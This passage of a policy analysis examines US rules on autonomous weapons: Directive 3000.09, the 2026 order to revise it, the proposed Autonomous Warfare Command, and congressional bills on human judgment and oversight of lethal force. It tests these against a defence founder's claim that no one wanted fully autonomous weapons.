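The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

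Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radars guarding a stretch of coast. She picks a drone that attacks only one type of military radar, confines it to 40 kilometres of shoreline and gives it two hours. The drone finds and destroys three radars that she has never seen. She decided how, when, where and why to use force, which could well satisfy the directive, but nobody approved the three attacks individually.

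The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, the Pentagon has to test it again.

These rules partly settle what a drone should do if it finds a new target after losing its communications link, a question the Tseng brothers left open in their interviews. If the target is outside the limits its commander set, the drone has to stop, because it cannot contact an operator. If the target is within those limits, the directive does not forbid an attack.

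Certain weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it reaches troops, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". All of these officials work in the Pentagon, so the department can approve an autonomous weapon without outside approval.

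The directive exempts several kinds of equipment, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. It therefore does not apply to the landmine in Palmer Luckey's argument or to an unarmed V-BAT.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update to DoD Directive 3000.09, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023). *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes the directive as a way to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". A weapon that chose its targets flawlessly would satisfy that concern about reliability, but not Tseng's objection, which was moral.

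In Tseng's defence, officials at the Pentagon, his biggest customer, describe the policy much as he does, so he was hardly making things up. In June 2026 one of them said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the official and Tseng both claim more than the directive says, and a statement to the press doesn't bind anyone.

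The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government also argued, in a second white paper in 2018, that weapons that automatically identify, select and attack targets could be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. Luckey made much the same argument six years later. The white paper is hard to reconcile with Tseng's claim that requiring a human decision "always" was and would be the military's position.

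### Was the military buying such weapons?

MacColl wrote in 2024 that the US military was not buying fully autonomous weapons but did not stop companies from making them. The claim about companies is right, and the claim about purchases is plausible, though outsiders can't confirm it. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not said publicly whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

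Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) came to a similar view. It found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive weapons of this kind, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not. It also inferred from the directive that the military does not currently authorise them. That inference seems too strong, because the directive sets out how officials could authorise such a weapon and does not list what they have approved.

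Military purchases are a poor guide to whether the military wants fully autonomous weapons, because the same drone can be fully autonomous or not depending on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. An operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. If the Pentagon removed that step, it could have a fully autonomous weapon without buying a new aircraft.

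The Congressional Research Service reports that senior defence officials have said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. They were describing a reluctant response, but they have still publicly considered the change that Tseng called "a crazy hypothetical".

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

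Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

Gallego's most unusual argument was about military bases. American forces depend on allies for bases and access to airspace, and an ally might withdraw that access after an American weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could therefore gain a great deal by tricking a poorly tested weapon into attacking an ally's citizens. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

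Most of the letter is about safety, and someone with no moral objection to autonomous weapons could have written it. Gallego also told NOTUS that once AI takes people out of the decision chain, "it becomes easier to kill people" and so easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. He thought Congress should take the opportunity to write the human role into law.

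It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, or what any new version contains. The order does not show that Trump wanted software to decide whom to kill. The passages that Gallego quoted are about speed, and the Pentagon could shorten its reviews without changing the standard of human judgment. But the policy was less settled than Tseng thought, since Trump told the Pentagon to reopen the document that sets it out, less than two years after Tseng dismissed the idea of a change in the American position.

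Changing the definitions could matter more than changing the standard. At present, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If the Pentagon allowed this, or let operators select a group as broad as "any armoured vehicle", software would choose more of the targets in weapons still classed as semi-autonomous.

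On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

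The command's mission statement is about building "unmanned capabilities" quickly and cheaply, which can include drones with remote pilots. Although the command's name suggests that the military has embraced what Tseng said it didn't want, the plan shows only that the Pentagon wants many more drones. It doesn't specify who will approve their attacks.

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. But the officials planning it wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passed, so Congress may find it easier to shape the command than to stop it.

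### What the law required in September 2024

When Tseng said that Congress didn't want a change, the main law on the subject was Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2024, which Congress had passed in December 2023 (Harris, 2023, *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*). According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. So the Pentagon could have weakened its standard of human judgment and then informed Congress.

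This only weakly supports Tseng. Members who ask to hear about changes to a policy evidently care about it, and perhaps they would have fought a bad change. But they chose not to write the policy into law, which would have stopped the Pentagon from changing it alone.

Congress asked for more information in each of the next two years. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. Neither provision restricts the weapons. The first, which lawmakers unveiled two months after TechCrunch published Tseng's remark, counts slightly against his claim, because they would have had little reason to require five years of reports on deploying weapons that no one wanted. But they may only have wanted to know whether any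 such weapons existed.

### What Congress tried to do in 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, when it approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The text would require the military to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

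Under this text, people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets, and the military must log failures and near misses. A weapon that chooses its own targets while a person watches could have all of these features. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and the Arms Control Association concluded that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

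The same text bans using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so the senators knew how to reserve a decision for people. For every other weapon, they chose to require only human responsibility and supervision, which is a much weaker demand than Tseng's "human decision".

Yet the supervision rule could be stricter in practice than it looks. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of a drone that has lost its communications link. If the Pentagon applied the rule strictly, it might have to keep such a drone from attacking, which is the case Luckey and Joe Lonsdale cared about most. The rule would change little if the Pentagon counted the limits set before launch as supervision.

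Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed part of the text. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), his provision would "effectively override" Trump's order to loosen the rules. This is true of the review process, since the Pentagon can't repeal a law, but less true of human judgment. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like, so the Pentagon would keep much of its freedom to interpret it.

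The Senate text may also require more testing than the military can do. It makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds that same year.

Some members of the House wanted a rule closer to Tseng's. On 17 July Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. At the 2024 hearing where Tseng testified, Jacobs had come closer to the ethical question than any other member.

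Axios reports that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. If the "or" means that oversight alone is enough, a person who watches the weapon and can stop it would satisfy the law without approving anything. The sponsors, like Tseng, state their principle more firmly than the bill's text supports.

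For its first five years, the law would also make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This addresses the danger that a person may approve a strike because a computer recommended it, which Tseng's principle misses. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States hit a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because its data was out of date. A second source would help in such a case only if it were more up to date than the first.

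The votes on the NDAA are poor evidence of what Congress thinks about autonomous weapons. Kelly voted against the bill that contained his own provision because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version, also because of the war. But the House Armed Services Committee had approved the House bill by 44 to 12 in June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

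The NDAA was still not law on 3 December 2026. That day, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step towards passing it in a package with a bill to keep the government open beyond 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Thune said the defence bill had come together well enough to pass, but he and his colleagues were still negotiating the package. It was unclear whether the Senate's rules on autonomy would survive. Two years earlier, lawmakers had tried to add several AI measures to the NDAA, but few reached the final text (Axios, 2024).

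Whether Tseng was right about Congress as of late 2026 therefore depends on what he meant by "that." The Senate committee's text supports him if he meant abandoning human judgment as a standard, because members of both parties agreed to make that standard law. The text counts against him if he meant accepting weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy must account for what America's adversaries bring to the battlefield, a position that leaves room for such weapons.

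Outside Washington, it was too strong to say that "no one" wanted fully autonomous weapons, even in 2024. By the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as Just Security notes. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets without an operator. Many governments and campaigners do share Tseng's objection. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before they spread, according to the Congressional Research Service, though the United States does not support one.
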